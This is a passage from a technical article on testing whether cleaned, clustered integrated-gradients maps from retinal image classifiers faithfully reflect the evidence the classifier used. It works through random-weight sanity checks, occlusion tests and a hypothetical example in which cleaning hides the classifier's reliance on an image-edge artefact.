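5. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, compute a new map and cluster it with the same settings. Repeat this with ten sets of random weights.

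Steps 2 to 4 need a few hundred forward passes and no gradients, which is less computation than computing one map averaged over 25 noisy copies.

**Clusters against random regions.** Painting over the clusters would lower the logit more than all 200 random placements do by chance about once in 201 tries. A stricter comparison places the same shapes on tissue as dark as the tissue in the clusters, because painting over any dark spot or vessel alters the photograph more than painting over plain tissue.

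If the classifier's output falls only slightly when the highlighted clusters are painted over, the clusters may still matter, because the output may be saturated and the remaining lesions may be enough to keep it high. A developer can then paint over everything the map doesn't highlight instead, although the resulting image looks much less like a real photograph.

**The discarded pixels.** The share of the evidence inside the clusters, calculated from completeness, is only as reliable as the attributions. Step 4 checks it by running the classifier. Suppose the results for one photograph are these:

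| Version of the photograph | Logit | Fall from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | – |
| Clusters painted over | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Discarded pixels painted over | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Both painted over | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Random scattered pixels painted over | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The clustering discarded more of the evidence than it kept. The random pixels in the last row are a control, because altering hundreds of separate pixels leaves a fine speckle that the network may react to. If altering random pixels had also lowered the logit by 1.1, the speckle could account for the whole effect. The separate falls for the two groups add up to 1.9, more than the 1.7 from altering both together, so their contributions overlap slightly.

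The randomised network's map will nearly always produce neat regions too, because a percentile threshold keeps the same number of pixels from any map. The test is therefore how much these regions overlap the original clusters. If the original clusters cover 2% of the retina, unrelated regions would have about 2% of their area inside them. An overlap of 40% would mean that the photograph's edges and brightness determine a good part of the regions.

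Clustering absolute values is especially risky here, because Adebayo and colleagues found that the old outline survived in them. Clustering only the positive pixels does not fully solve the problem. If the signs over a bright exudate become random, about half of its pixels are still positive, often densely enough to form a cluster. A better check is to add up all the attributions inside the cluster's outline, including the negative ones. For 100 pixels with attributions of +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the positive ones add up to about 0.5, but the full sum is typically only 0.1 from zero.

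Testers can also repeat step 5 with a network trained on shuffled labels, which requires a full training run but gives more realistic weights. A hospital usually can't do either version of step 5 with a finished product, but it can still carry out steps 2 to 4 if the product displays its scores and accepts edited photographs.

Published work on clustered maps covers only part of this testing. The paper on NaIA-RD reports none of these tests for its circles. Gong and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on superpixels, which show whether following the image's edges improves a ranking, but not how the classifier uses pixels that the display removed.

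### Better agreement, worse faithfulness

The tests matter most where cleaning makes a map look more medically plausible. Cleaning rules are usually based on the assumption that lesions are compact, cover more than a few pixels, and don't lie at the edge of the image. The regions left after cleaning therefore tend to resemble lesions, even if the classifier relied on something else.

Suppose a logit rises by 2.0 from the baseline, 0.8 of it because of a haemorrhage and 1.2 because of a notch at the edge of the camera's field of view. The raw map highlights 60 pixels in the haemorrhage and 90 in the notch, so its precision against an expert's outline of the haemorrhage is 0.4. Deleting clusters at the edge raises the precision to 1, but the cleaned map accounts for only 40% of the rise and hides a serious flaw in the classifier, which relied more on the notch than on the haemorrhage.

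Comparisons of methods give the argument some support. On skin images, Saarela and Geogieva (2022), in *Robustness, Stability, and Fidelity of Explanations*, found that integrated gradients did better on stability and robustness than LIME, which fits a simple substitute model around one prediction, though LIME's explanations seemed more intuitive. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* judged XRAI maps of chest X-rays easier to interpret than integrated gradients maps, but XRAI scored lower when the test tracked class probability. Neither result is decisive, because stability isn't faithfulness and random pixels also beat XRAI in that test. Chakroborty (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a thesis on detecting Alzheimer's disease in MRI, also warns that common ways of validating a map can mislead people about its faithfulness.

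The best reply is that the raw map is also imperfect. Some of its dots come from using too few integration steps, and others reflect small fluctuations that barely change the output. Removing these dots can improve both agreement and faithfulness. Kowsar and colleagues' ImageNet results for ResNet-50 are consistent with this. Averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies raised the insertion score from 0.32 to 0.50 and lowered sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.20, while the deletion score stayed almost the same (0.055 and 0.058). Also, any display a doctor can use has to leave out most of the attributions.

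This reply is convincing for pixels that can be painted over with little effect on the classifier's output. It doesn't justify a rule that removes pixels because of their position, their size or their failure to look like disease. Such a rule would treat the notch as noise, and only running the classifier with the notch removed would show that the logit falls by more than half.
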